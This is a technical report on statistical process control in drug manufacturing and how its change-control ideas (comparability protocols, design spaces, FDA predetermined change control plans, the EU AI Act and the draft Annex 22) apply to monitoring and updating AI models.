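A Cpk of 1 means that the mean is three standard deviations from the nearer specification limit. Suppose a tablet's batch averages must lie between 95 and 105 mg, and those so far have a mean of 100.5 mg and a standard deviation of 1 mg. The upper limit is 4.5 standard deviations from the mean and the lower limit is 5.5, so Cpk is 4.5/3, or 1.5. The control limits are 97.5 and 103.5 mg. A new filler then raises the mean to 102 mg without changing the standard deviation.

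| | Mean 100.5 mg | Mean 102 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Cpk | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Batches outside the specification | about 3 in a million | about 1 in 740 |
| Batches outside the old control limits | about 1 in 370 | about 1 in 15 |

With the old control limits, the company will wait about 15 batches on average for a signal. If it looked only for batches that failed the specification, it would wait about 740. The chance that any of the first 15 batches fails is about 2 percent, so the chart will usually reveal the problem before a batch fails.

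Fifteen batches is still a long time for a company that makes 20 a year, and about a third of the time the chart will give no signal even then. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, explains that ordinary charts are slow to reveal small shifts because each point leaves out earlier results. It recommends charts that combine past results, such as the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart. To watch for a rise, the company takes the amount by which each batch exceeds the old mean, subtracts half a standard deviation, and keeps a running total that never goes below zero. In the example, the total grows by about 1 mg per batch (1.5 minus 0.5). With an alarm at 5 mg, the chart signals after about six batches.

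Companies can also add rules to an ordinary chart, such as treating eight results in a row on the same side of the average as a signal. These rules detect shifts sooner but cause more false alarms. With 20 charts and 20 batches a year, a company plots 400 points and can expect about one false alarm a year from the three-sigma limits alone. The four popular Western Electric rules would raise that to about four. Each false alarm may lead to an investigation that finds nothing, and staff who have been through several may take the next signal less seriously.

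### Why stability comes first

An FDA inspector may object if a company defends its process by quoting a Cpk without first showing that the process is stable. *PROC CAPABILITY and General Statements*, a SAS statistics manual, explains that an unstable process isn't predictable, so nobody can meaningfully estimate its capability.

Suppose the tablet's average had climbed steadily from 99 to 102 mg over 30 batches, with a random scatter of about 0.45 mg around the trend. The 30 results would have a mean of 100.5 mg and a standard deviation of 1 mg, so the formula would again give a Cpk of 1.5. But if the climb continued for another 30 batches, the average would reach the specification limit, and about half of the batches made at that point would fail. A chart of the results in order would show the trend at once.

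Even for a stable process, Cpk is hard to estimate from a few batches. If the estimate from 30 batches is 1.5, the true value could plausibly lie between 1.1 and 1.9, according to an approximate formula from NIST. With 100 batches, the number NIST recommends for capability studies, the range narrows to between 1.3 and 1.7. Making 100 batches would take five years at 20 a year, so a company that makes a product rarely may never know its Cpk with much precision.

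### How well companies do it

There is some evidence that these figures predict trouble. In *Quality Testing of Difficult-to-Make Prescription Pharmaceutical Products Marketed in the US* (2020), Fisher, Viehmann and colleagues report on 252 samples of difficult-to-make tablets and capsules that FDA staff bought or collected from 46 firms and tested. Every sample met the official standards for the two attributes tested, evenness of dose and speed of dissolution, but some met them by wider margins than others. They calculated Ppk, which resembles Cpk but uses long-term variation. For dissolution, 11 manufacturers had a group of products with a Ppk below 1.33, a benchmark in many industries.

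Over the next three years, manufacturers with an above-median Ppk for dissolution sent the FDA an average of 0.22 reports of serious quality problems with the sampled products, while the others sent an average of 2.1. Some of the difference may have other causes, such as how much each firm sells, and Fisher and colleagues note that more sampling could change the Ppk values of individual manufacturers. The difference still suggests that a company can learn something from batches that pass.

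It is unclear whether companies look for shifts in their processes. Tébar, Sáez and O'Connor surveyed 28 companies in Spain and Portugal for *Reimagining CPV for a Pharma 4.0™ World* (2022). They estimated that about 20 percent probably did not comply with the rules on continued verification, half complied but made little use of the results, and nearly 30 percent had systems that could use them fully. They also thought that 46 percent might not have real continued verification, because they reported on it only once a year. This test is strict, since PIC/S normally allows up to a year between reports. But PIC/S also expects companies to recognise bad trends promptly, and a company that examines its data only for the annual report could miss a shift for 20 batches.

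Collecting the data is part of the difficulty. Only 18 percent of the companies that Tébar and colleagues surveyed could gather the data for one product in under an hour, while others needed four hours or more. A quarter had estimated the cost of automating the work, and their estimates ranged from €300,000 to €1 million over two to five years.

A survey by ECA, a European training organisation for the industry, had more favourable results. Of its 34 participants, 90 percent reported no problems with statistical process control and 85 percent used capability indices. Yet 9 percent accepted capability values below 1.0, and only 9 percent used CUSUM charts. People who answer a survey about control charts are probably more interested in them than most. Elsewhere, ECA's *Ongoing/Continued Process Verification* quotes a European inspector, Franz Schönfeld, who told a course that "your validation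 is only as good as your last batch", and describes this stage as still a challenge for the industry.

ISPE's *FDA's 2011 Process Validation Guidance* (2024), a review by the society's validation team, finds that many organisations have made more progress with continued verification than with the earlier stages. It also finds that few process experts are statisticians and that even fewer statisticians know the process. Companies that never worked out which variables matter tend to chart everything, and then can't keep up with the results. Many companies also lack proper development data for their older products. An AI developer may similarly have a great deal of data about a model's behaviour but little understanding of what causes it.

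### Charting a model's errors

The chart for a model that makes yes-or-no decisions uses the share of wrong answers. Suppose that the vial inspection model has an error rate of 2 percent, and that each week inspectors examine 500 randomly chosen vials and compare their verdicts with the model's. Chance alone makes the weekly rate vary, with a standard deviation of

σ = √(0.02 × 0.98/500) = 0.63 percentage points

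The upper control limit is therefore 2 + 3 × 0.63, or about 3.9 percent. Inspectors normally find about 10 errors a week, and it takes 20 to cross the limit.

If a change in the lighting then raises the error rate to 3 percent, they will find about 15 errors a week. The chance of finding 20 or more in any given week is roughly one in eight, so detecting the rise takes about eight weeks on average. A line that fills 50,000 vials a week would produce about 4,000 extra errors in that time. A CUSUM chart would shorten the wait to about five weeks, and examining 2,000 vials a week would shorten it to less than two.

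An overall error rate can also hide the errors that matter most. If one vial in 1,000 contains glass, a random sample of 500 includes such a vial only about once every two weeks. If the model suddenly missed all the glass, the overall error rate would rise only from 2 to about 2.1 percent. The company therefore needs a separate chart for missed glass, based on vials with known particles that it deliberately sends through the line.

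### Drift in the inputs and in performance

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) applies the same reasoning to medical AI. It proposes comparing a sample from before the model went into use with one from afterwards. A statistical test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large. The hospital sets the acceptable rate of false alarms in advance, as a drug company does when it chooses three-sigma limits. The method applies to images, text or patient records, provided the hospital can represent them as numbers.

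The monitoring checks separately for shifts in the data and for loss of performance. The data can shift in two ways. In covariate shift, or input drift, the cases themselves change, for example because a hospital starts to treat older patients. In concept drift, the right answers for similar cases change. If the drug company starts rejecting vials for smaller particles than before, its images look the same, but the model is now wrong about some of them.

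Input drift is the easiest to monitor because nobody has to establish the right answers. The company could compare the average brightness of this week's 50,000 images with that of 50,000 images from qualification. But with such large samples, even trivial differences are statistically significant. If brightness has a standard deviation of 10 units, a difference of 0.2 units is more than three standard errors, though it may have no effect on the verdicts. Testing many features adds to the unnecessary alarms. With 20 independent features and a 5 percent false-alarm rate for each, the company can expect one false alarm a week.

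Input drift by itself is also a poor guide to whether the model still works. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect and correct the decline of medical AI, criticises most research for detecting shifts without assessing their effect on performance. It suggests testing the monitoring itself by simulating shifts before the model goes into use. The drug company could darken a set of test images step by step and record when the alarm sounds and when the model starts to make more errors. If the errors come first, the alarm is not sensitive enough. Engineers do much the same when they deliberately disturb a continuous tablet line.

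A drug company that gets a signal looks for the cause before it changes anything. According to *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy*, most correction methods for medical AI instead apply a standard remedy as soon as performance falls, whatever the cause. If a dirty lens caused the vial model's errors, retraining the model on blurred images might lower the error rate for a while. Cleaning the lens would be better, and the retrained model might do badly once the lens was clean.

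### Late and missing labels

To measure performance, the company needs labels, which are the right answers for a sample of cases. Inspectors can label a vial in a minute, but in medicine labels are often "delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" (*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*).

When a model predicts which patients will return to hospital within 90 days, nobody can label a prediction as wrong until the 90 days are over, so the chart always shows how the model performed about 13 weeks earlier. If the error rate rose from 2 to 3 percent with 500 cases a week, as in the vial example, the rise would take about 21 weeks to show. By then the hospital may have used the model on thousands more patients.

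The model can also affect its own labels. If doctors give extra care to the patients it flags, some of those patients will stay well as a result, and the model will appear to have been wrong about them. A hospital that retrained the model on these results could teach it to stop flagging the patients its warnings help. The vial model has a similar problem if inspectors look only at the vials it rejects.

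Some researchers try to estimate a model's performance without labels, for example by using a second model's answers, or even the model's own, as substitutes. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* considers this promising but warns that inaccurate substitute labels can spread bias. If both models learned from images with the same kind of glass, they may make the same mistakes on a new kind and agree perfectly. The company would then see no sign of a problem, like the tablet maker whose biased sensor showed no error. Substitute labels are more useful for choosing which vials a person should examine, because when two models disagree, at least one must be wrong. A person would still need to examine some randomly chosen vials to detect errors that both models make.

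### A baseline for a model that keeps learning

Control limits describe how a process behaved during a stable period. A frozen model provides such a period, because any later change in its error rate must come from changes in the inputs, the correct answers for those inputs, or the equipment around the model. The draft European rules on AI in drug manufacturing, discussed in a later section, would require companies to monitor inputs and performance even for frozen models. If a model updates itself after every shift, each week's results come from several versions, and a rise in errors could also be caused by what the model has learned.

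Regularly recalculating the limits to fit the latest version can prevent the chart from detecting a slow rise in the error rate. If the error rate rises by 0.05 percentage points a week, it is never more than about 0.3 points above the average of the previous ten weeks. The limit is about two points above that average and rises with it, so the chart could easily run for a year without a signal while the error rate climbed from 2 to 4.6 percent. A chart that kept the original limit of 3.9 percent would more likely than not signal within 20 weeks.

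Supporters of adaptive models can reply that a model may change as long as the company's results remain stable. PAT already works this way, since blending times may vary if the powder is evenly mixed. Regulators also allow continuous process verification, which is different from continued verification. ISPE's *Process Validation in Context of Small Molecule DS and DP Continuous Manufacturing* describes it as an alternative to traditional validation in which the company monitors and evaluates the process continuously. PIC/S calls its applications "typically adaptive (learning) systems", but the guide is referring to processes that use PAT or multivariate statistics, and it requires companies to validate the models behind them. It does not settle whether those models may retrain themselves.

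For an AI model, the baseline could be a fixed reference set of cases with known answers, together with limits on the errors in actual use. A reference set is more sensitive to changes in the model than fresh samples of the same size. Suppose the original version makes 100 errors on 5,000 vials and a later version makes 130. If each version were tested on a separate sample, the difference would be about two standard errors, which chance could produce fairly often. If both were tested on the same vials, the company could count the verdicts that changed. If the later version made 60 new errors and corrected 30 old ones, the difference would be more than three standard errors.

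Using the reference set alongside a weekly sample from the line also helps to locate a problem.

| Errors on the reference set | Errors on the line | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Rising | The vials, the camera or the right answers have changed |
| Rising | Rising | Learning has made the model worse |
| Rising | Steady | The model is losing skills that current production doesn't require |

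The last row matters even though the line is working well. If the model can no longer reliably inspect vials from an old supplier, the company will have a problem when it next buys from that supplier.

A reference set can't reveal errors on cases it doesn't contain. Suppose that 4 percent of production now comes in a new kind of vial, and that the model misjudges 30 percent of them. Its score on the reference set stays the same, while the overall error rate on the line rises to about 3.1 percent, an increase the company would take about six weeks to detect. If the company charted the new vials separately, it would find about six errors among the 20 in the first week's sample, when it would normally expect fewer than one. But it has to know that the vials are different, and each extra chart brings more false alarms.

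The set also goes out of date when the right answers change, and it gradually becomes less useful if developers use the results to choose between versions. Limits on outcomes, such as complaints about glass, can catch some problems the set misses, but slowly. If one vial in 1,000 contains glass and the model misses 1 percent of these, a line that fills 50,000 vials a week lets through one bad vial every two weeks. If users notice and report one in ten, the company receives a complaint about every 20 weeks. If the model started to miss three times as many, complaints would come about every seven weeks, and it could take most of a year to be confident that anything had changed.

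The company can keep the set useful by adding new kinds of vial as they appear, as long as it scores the original cases separately. The new cases need their own baseline, and the model's first results on them may not be good enough to serve as one. Somebody has to decide what error rate is acceptable for the new vials before the model starts to learn from them.

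## Approving changes before they are made

Before changing a process or model, a company can ask its regulator to agree to the criteria the updated version must meet. Drug companies in the United States have been able to do this for more than twenty years. The FDA now offers makers of AI-enabled medical devices a similar arrangement, the predetermined change control plan. The plan, which the FDA approves in advance, sets out which changes the company may later make to an AI system and how it will test each one.

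### Why companies leave approved processes alone

When the FDA approves a drug, it also approves the company's description of how it makes the drug. The company must notify the FDA of every change beyond the range allowed in that description, except trivial ones such as spelling corrections. Van Buskirk, Asotra and colleagues (2014), in *Best Practices for the Development, Scale-up, and Post-approval Change Control*, explain that the relationship between a product's attributes and its quality was historically not well understood. The FDA therefore protected quality through tight specifications, based on batches companies had already made, and through limits on changes to the process.

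In their view, this prescriptive approach has made companies reluctant to change their processes and equipment, even to improve them. A small improvement may save less than the filing costs, and a company that sells the drug in many countries may have to file in each one.

Suppose a company mixes tablet powder with a lubricant that stops the tablets from sticking to the press. It runs the blender at 15 revolutions per minute (rpm) for 16 minutes, or 240 revolutions. Too few revolutions leave the lubricant uneven, while too many make it coat the other particles, so the tablets dissolve too slowly. The company wants to run the blender at 20 rpm for 12 minutes, which is also 240 revolutions and saves four minutes per batch, but its approved range is 14 to 16 rpm.

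### Grading changes by risk

Regulators first made changes easier by asking for less paperwork when the risk was lower. In 1991 and 1992 the FDA, the *Pharmacopeia* and a society of pharmaceutical scientists held workshops on changes to tablets and capsules. They graded changes in ingredients, process, scale and manufacturing site by their likely effect on the product. The FDA later used the same approach in its guidance on "scale-up and post-approval changes" (SUPAC).

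US rules now recognise three grades of change. For a major change, the company sends the FDA a supplement to its application and waits for approval. For a moderate change, it also sends a supplement, but unless the FDA objects, it can start selling the changed product immediately or after 30 days, depending on the change. It can describe a minor change in its next annual report. Van Buskirk and colleagues point out that a change that raises doubts about safety needs prior approval, whatever its suggested grade.

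Under SUPAC, a mixing speed outside the approved range is a moderate change. The company would make tablets at 20 rpm, check that they dissolve like the old ones, start a stability study, and file a supplement. If it wanted to mix at 22 rpm a year later, it would have to file again.

The grade depends mostly on the type of change and much less on what the company knows about its process. A company with years of experiments at 20 rpm files the same supplement as one that has never tried that speed.

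### Agreeing on the tests first

A comparability protocol lets the company and the FDA agree on the tests before a change is made. FDA's *Comparability Protocols for Postapproval Changes to the Chemistry, Manufacturing, and Controls Information* (2022) defines it as a comprehensive, prospectively written plan for assessing how a proposed manufacturing change affects the drug. According to Brennan's *Postapproval CMC Changes* (2016), the FDA published a draft on these protocols in February 2003 and replaced it with another in 2016.

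The company writes a protocol that describes the change, the tests and the results that would count as a pass. Once the FDA has reviewed and approved the protocol, the company can make the change, run the tests and, if the product passes, report the change in a lower category than it would otherwise need. If the product fails, the company cannot go ahead under the protocol.

For the blender, the protocol might allow any speed from 14 to 24 rpm at 240 revolutions. The company would have to make three batches at the new speed and show that the lubricant and drug were evenly mixed and that at least 80 percent of the drug dissolved within 30 minutes. It could then put the change to 20 rpm in its annual report.

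This saves little the first time, because the FDA has to review the protocol and the company still has to run the tests. It saves more if the company later moves to 22 rpm under the same protocol. It also has a scientific advantage, since the company can't choose limits to fit results it has already seen.

### Movement that does not count as a change

With a design space, the company does most of the testing before approval. ICH defines a design space in its guideline Q8 as a combination of material properties and process settings that a company has shown to assure quality. The important word in the definition is "multidimensional", because a setting that is safe by itself may be unsafe in combination with another. Suppose the company's experiments gave these results:

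| Speed | Time | Total revolutions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 rpm | 16 minutes | 240 | Good tablets |
| 20 rpm | 12 minutes | 240 | Good tablets |
| 12 rpm | 10 minutes | 120 | Uneven lubricant |
| 24 rpm | 20 minutes | 480 | Tablets dissolve too slowly |

If the FDA approved separate ranges of 12 to 24 rpm and 10 to 20 minutes, those ranges would include both of the bad combinations. The company could instead propose a speed of 12 to 24 rpm and a total of 200 to 320 revolutions, if further experiments support the whole region. Once the FDA has approved this design space, moving to 20 rpm for 12 minutes does not count as a regulatory change, and the company needs only its own change control. Moving outside the design space is a regulatory change and normally requires a filing.

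The method is expensive because the company has to map the region. A map made with a small laboratory blender may also be wrong for a large one. Van Buskirk and colleagues also warn that companies can't apply these practices to older products developed without systematic studies.

A few learning systems could have a design space. One is the controller described earlier, whose software could choose any correction factor between 0.2 and 0.8. But nobody can run enough experiments to find which combinations of a neural network's millions of parameters are safe.

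### Deciding which details are binding

An application to sell a drug contains so much detail that companies and regulators could disagree about which details a company was free to change. ICH addressed this in its guideline Q12, adopted in November 2019. Under Q12, the company proposes a list of "established conditions", the details necessary to assure quality, and a reporting grade for changes to each. It can change the remaining details under its own quality system. Q12 also includes a post-approval change management protocol, which works much like a comparability protocol. *Comparability protocols* (Eglovitch, 2022) reports that the FDA's final guidance of 2022 incorporated Q12's principles.

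Whether the company must report a change to the blender's speed depends on how well it understands the blender. If it has done few experiments, it would probably list both speed and time as established conditions, and would have to report the move to 20 rpm. If it has shown that only the number of revolutions matters within a certain range of speeds, it could list that number and the range, and change the speed within that range without reporting it.

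Q12 allows a third approach, in which companies that measure the result of each step as it happens can make those results the main established conditions and leave more of the settings free. This is the closest drug rules come to letting the developer of an adaptive model change anything inside it as long as its performance holds, as the developer would like. But the approach requires a reliable measurement of performance. A sensor can measure whether powder is evenly mixed before the batch goes further, but the vial inspection model's ordinary output doesn't show how much glass it missed.

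Adoption has been uneven. The European Union already accepted change protocols, but when it introduced Q12, it warned that established conditions did not fully fit its existing law on changes to medicines.

### The FDA's plan for AI-enabled devices

The FDA reviews a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Significant changes generally need another submission. In 2019 the FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan to let AI devices improve without a new submission. Congress gave these plans an explicit legal basis on 29 December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, a company needs no new submission for changes consistent with a plan the FDA has authorised.

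FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the three-part plan from the December 2024 version (FDA, 2024). In a hypothetical example from the 2024 version, a company has software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The company wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms.

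The company first describes the modifications it plans to make. The FDA wants these to be limited in number, specific, and testable. In this case, the company would say that it will retrain the model on more data of the same kind to lower the false-alarm rate, while still detecting almost as many unstable patients as the original model did.

The modification protocol then explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. Suppose the original model detects 90 percent of unstable patients and the update may lose no more than two percentage points. A retrained model that detects 89 percent in a test of 500 unstable patients doesn't pass, because the 95 percent lower bound is about 86.7 percent and the true rate could easily be below 88. The same score would pass with about 2,650 unstable patients. The company has to show that any loss is within the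 limit, and a small test that fails to detect a loss doesn't show this.

The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each modification, how the modifications affect one another, and their cumulative effect. For each modification, the company has to compare the original device with a version that has only that change. It also has to explain how its tests will keep the device safe and effective.

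If the retrained model passes, the company records the change, updates the labelling and releases the new version. If it fails and the company can't resolve the failure, the company must record this and keep the modification out of the device. The FDA allows a retest if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. Retesting is reasonable when a file was corrupted, but without strict limits it could be misused, like the retests that let contaminated batches of intravenous fluid pass.

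If a manufacturer departs from the plan, the device would generally count as adulterated, the term US law also applies to a drug made outside good manufacturing practice.

### What falls outside a plan

A plan can't change a device's intended use. The FDA also expects most changes to the stated patients or conditions to be too difficult to judge in advance. Its hypothetical examples show where the line falls:

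| Device | Change allowed by the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Fewer false alarms, with almost the same detection rate | A claim to predict instability before it starts |
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet stated minimums | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for a particular group of patients | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
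| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Better detection, and more types of X-ray machine | Detecting a collapsed lung |

The ventilator example shows that the FDA authorises the test along with the change. A company that makes the planned modification but judges it by a different standard is outside the plan. Changing the plan usually requires a new authorisation too.

The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, in which software changes the model without a person reviewing each version. The company must state which changes will be automatic, how often to expect them, and whether all devices will receive the same update or each hospital will get its own version. In its guidance, the FDA suggests setting limits on automatic updates and discussing them with its reviewers early. By late 2024, however, the agency had not authorised any adaptive AI-enabled device, according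 to an FDA official cited by Healthcare Dive.

### Whether the idea came from drug regulation

Comparability protocols and predetermined change control plans are very similar. In both, the company describes a change, writes the tests and pass criteria, and gets the FDA's agreement before making the change. Comparability protocols are older. The first draft guidance on them came out in 2003, and the FDA's proposal for AI came out in 2019.

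However, the FDA writes that the AI plan drew on its existing reviews of devices, an international scheme for rating the risk of medical software, its framework for weighing benefits and risks, its guidance on changes to devices, and its approach to a device's whole lifecycle. It does not mention comparability protocols. The FDA's drug centre helped to issue the 2024 guidance, so its staff could have contributed ideas from drug regulation. The evidence shows that the plan closely resembles comparability protocols, but it doesn't prove that the protocols directly influenced the plan.

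A successful comparability protocol usually moves a change to a lower reporting grade, while an AI plan removes the need for a new submission. The device company therefore has more freedom after approval, and the FDA has more reason to examine the plan closely before approving it.

### Few devices have one

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) studied how common such plans are in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. According to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), they identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43, or 5.4 percent, had a plan. The FDA authorised the first device with a plan in the third quarter of 2023, so the share for the whole period may understate more recent use.

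The researchers found all four elements they sought in 72 percent of the plans: a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users. The other plans may have included all four in the version the FDA saw but not in the public documents. But doctors can't evaluate information missing from the public documents, and a hospital needs to know when a device's performance may change.

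Dabek and colleagues call the low numbers a possible missed opportunity but could not identify the barriers. The work of preparing a plan is probably one of them. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, acknowledges in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) that plans make the first submission more complex for both companies and regulators, and that not every country accepts them. Some companies may also not need a plan. Vertex's models for checking tablet powder went years between updates, and a device company with an equally stable model would gain little from planning for frequent retraining.

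Fibresolve is software that helps to diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised its plan for changes together with the original device, and the maker has since used the plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a later update to the model. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it correctly clears). The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. They also had to show that the update was not meaningfully worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients. Fibresolve's model stays frozen between updates, so this is an example of planned retraining rather than learning in use.

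### The European Union's version

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems. After a "substantial modification" to a system, the provider must repeat the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after it goes on the market do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

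This rule is more explicit about learning systems than the FDA's guidance, but much less explicit about the evidence. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how much detail the description needs. A vague description such as "the model will improve with new data" might satisfy one assessor and not another. The FDA leaves less room for such disagreement because it asks for a test and a pass criterion for each change. The paper also notes that "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in the EU's medical device rules, so a company may have to judge the same update by two standards.

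The Act as adopted in 2024 set Article 43(4) to apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, the rule does not yet apply to medical devices, and there is no practical experience of how strictly assessors will interpret it.

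### When a list of changes is enough

A plan can name the task, the kind of data and the result that a new version must achieve without predicting what the model will learn. The maker of the intensive-care monitor can write such a plan without knowing which parameters will change or by how much. This makes the method suitable for a narrow model with a good test, even if nobody understands how the model works. The vial inspection model would qualify if each new version had to pass a test with enough bad vials before release. Because it is factory software, however, it would need a comparability protocol or a similar agreement instead of a device plan.

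Learning without a defined goal is much harder to cover in a plan approved in advance. In the FDA's example, the retrained monitor unexpectedly gains the ability to predict instability before it begins. The plan does not allow the company to advertise this ability, because it includes no agreed way to test it. That ability is useful and the company notices it, but a model with many uses could also acquire a harmful behaviour that nobody thought to test for. An assistant that learns from doctors' notes might start to repeat one hospital's outdated dosing advice, and a plan that permitted it to "learn from notes" would have no applicable pass criterion.

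In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce text or other content. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that such devices may change continuously, or perform worse over time, without any separate modification that would trigger a new check. She thinks that predetermined plans could help. But she also criticises the FDA's discussion paper for not explaining how companies should define the requirements from which acceptance criteria follow. Without those criteria, a plan would only record that the model is going to change. (Updates that an outside vendor makes to a general-purpose model raise a further difficulty, which a later section covers.)

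### Many small changes that each pass

Small losses can add up unnoticed if a company compares each version only with the previous one. If every update to the intensive-care model lowers its detection rate by 0.8 points, each loss is within the two-point limit. Comparing each version with the original would stop the third update, because the detection rate would fall to 87.6 percent, below the minimum of 88.

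The FDA therefore recommends comparing a new version with both the original device and the latest one. The Fibresolve update took its overall targets from the original device, but the developers compared its results for groups of patients against those of the previous version. That makes no difference at the first update, when the previous version is the original. But after ten updates under the same rule, the model could be much worse for a small group even if the overall result held steady.

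The baseline can also shift away from the original version. When a company later submits a new application, the FDA wants to know how the current device performs but does not intend to re-review changes already made under the plan. If the newly authorised version becomes the baseline for a new plan, the device could lose another two points. After three rounds the total loss could be six points, even though every update stayed within its limit. Reviewers can prevent this by asking for the first version's results and keeping them as the baseline.

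Changes can also add up. The skin-lesion software might lose one point from retraining and one from a new smartphone, each within the limit of 1.5 points, but lose two or more when a doctor uses the retrained model on that phone. Three optional changes can produce eight versions of a device (2 × 2 × 2), and ten can produce 1,024. No company will test that many, which is a good reason for the FDA to ask for a short list of changes. IMDRF advises companies to assess changes individually and together.

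### Using the same test too often

A plan usually saves money by letting the company reuse its test data, but each reuse makes a passing score less convincing. Suppose a model is right in 90 percent of cases and an update must score at least 91 percent on 1,000 test cases. The score has a standard deviation of about 0.95 points from chance alone, so a version that is only as accurate as the original has roughly a 15 percent chance of passing. If the developers try 20 such versions, and their scores vary independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 96 percent.

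Versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure would be lower. But developers who see which cases a version got wrong can adjust the next version to fit those cases, which raises the score without a matching improvement for new patients. The FDA asks companies that reuse test data how they will prevent this, but lets them choose the method.

Using new test cases for every update is safest, but it is expensive when the cases are rare. A company can do fairly well without them if it limits what its developers learn from the tests. For the vial inspection model, the earlier figure of 299 bad vials without a miss applies only if the company tests one version. If it may try up to 20 versions before a release, it can keep the same overall confidence by dividing the permitted 5 percent chance of error by 20. Each version must then pass a test of about 600 bad vials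 without a miss.

Twenty attempts need only twice as many vials as one. This works if the developers learn only that a version failed, not which vials it missed, so someone outside the development team has to hold the vials and run the test. Once a version passes and its developers start on the next release, the company should replace at least some of the vials, because the old ones have already influenced which model is in use.

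## Allowing only frozen models: the draft European rules on AI in drug manufacturing

A company that holds back each new version of a model until it passes a fresh test is using a series of frozen models. In July 2025 European regulators proposed allowing only frozen models for critical work in drug factories. Their six-page draft would become Annex 22 of the EU's GMP guidelines and supplement Annex 11, which covers computerised systems. EMA's working group of inspectors wrote it in cooperation with PIC/S, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*.

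The rules would also affect factories outside Europe. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that companies exporting to the EU must meet its GMP rules wherever they operate. IFPMA, the drug industry's international federation, adds in its position paper *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026) that the annexes count as regulation and that other countries may adopt this one through PIC/S. Regulators have since begun to reconsider the main exclusions, and the text was still a draft in November 2026.

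### Which models the draft would allow

PIC/S's *Annex 22* applies to trained models in critical uses, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. These models must be frozen and deterministic (identical inputs always give identical outputs). Adaptive models, models with random outputs, generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". A company may use generative AI for less critical work if a qualified person is responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

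The requirement for deterministic output means only that a model must give the same result whenever it receives identical input. Two photographs of the same tablet differ slightly, so a deterministic model may accept one and reject the other. It can also make the same mistake every time. The benefit is that an investigator can run a stored image through the model months later and get the same result.

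The draft does not make clear whether a model that has fixed parameters but keeps notes counts as frozen. Its glossary defines a frozen model by its parameters, so an assistant that reads its own notes from earlier cases would qualify. But its scope section describes frozen models as ones that do not adapt their performance by taking in new data, which the assistant does. This makes little difference at present because such assistants run on language models, which the draft excludes, but it would matter if the final version allowed them. Drapeau notes that the draft never mentions agents, which are AI systems that carry out a chain of steps and take actions, so a company has to classify each agent by its properties.

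### Describing the job of a tablet camera

Suppose a factory makes a coated tablet in three strengths. Inspectors watch the tablets pass on a belt and remove any with cracks, chips, dark specks or faulty coating. The company wants to replace the inspectors with a camera and a frozen image model. The model's output alone will determine which tablets go into bottles, so this is a critical use.

Before the acceptance test, an expert on the process has to approve a description of the task and of all the common and rare images the model may receive. Here the images might show tablets lying on edge, dust on the lens and tablets from two presses. The company also divides the images into subgroups where relevant. With three strengths and four kinds of defect, it would have twelve subgroups of defective tablets.

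The subgroups matter because a good overall score can hide a failure to find something rare but dangerous, such as a speck of metal.

The draft requires enough test data in every subgroup for "adequate statistical confidence", but gives no number. By the same calculation as for the vials, showing a miss rate below one in 100 would take 299 defective tablets per subgroup without a miss, or 3,588 in all. Even a model that missed only one defective tablet in 1,000 would pass that test less than 3 percent of the time. With 773 defective tablets per subgroup and up to three misses allowed in each, the same model would pass about 91 percent of the time, but the company would need 9,276 defective tablets.

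Finding 773 cracked tablets of one strength may take longer than training the model. If one tablet in 10,000 has a crack, a company would have to make nearly eight million tablets to get that many. Staff could crack tablets by hand, but those cracks may not look like the ones a press makes. The draft advises against using generative AI to create test images and requires any company that does so to justify it fully.

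### Doing at least as well as the inspectors

The acceptance criteria must be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces. The company therefore has to measure how well its inspectors perform. Drapeau writes that most organisations have never done this. IFPMA raises the same difficulty and suspects that regulators hold digital systems to a higher standard than people because they are less familiar with digital systems.

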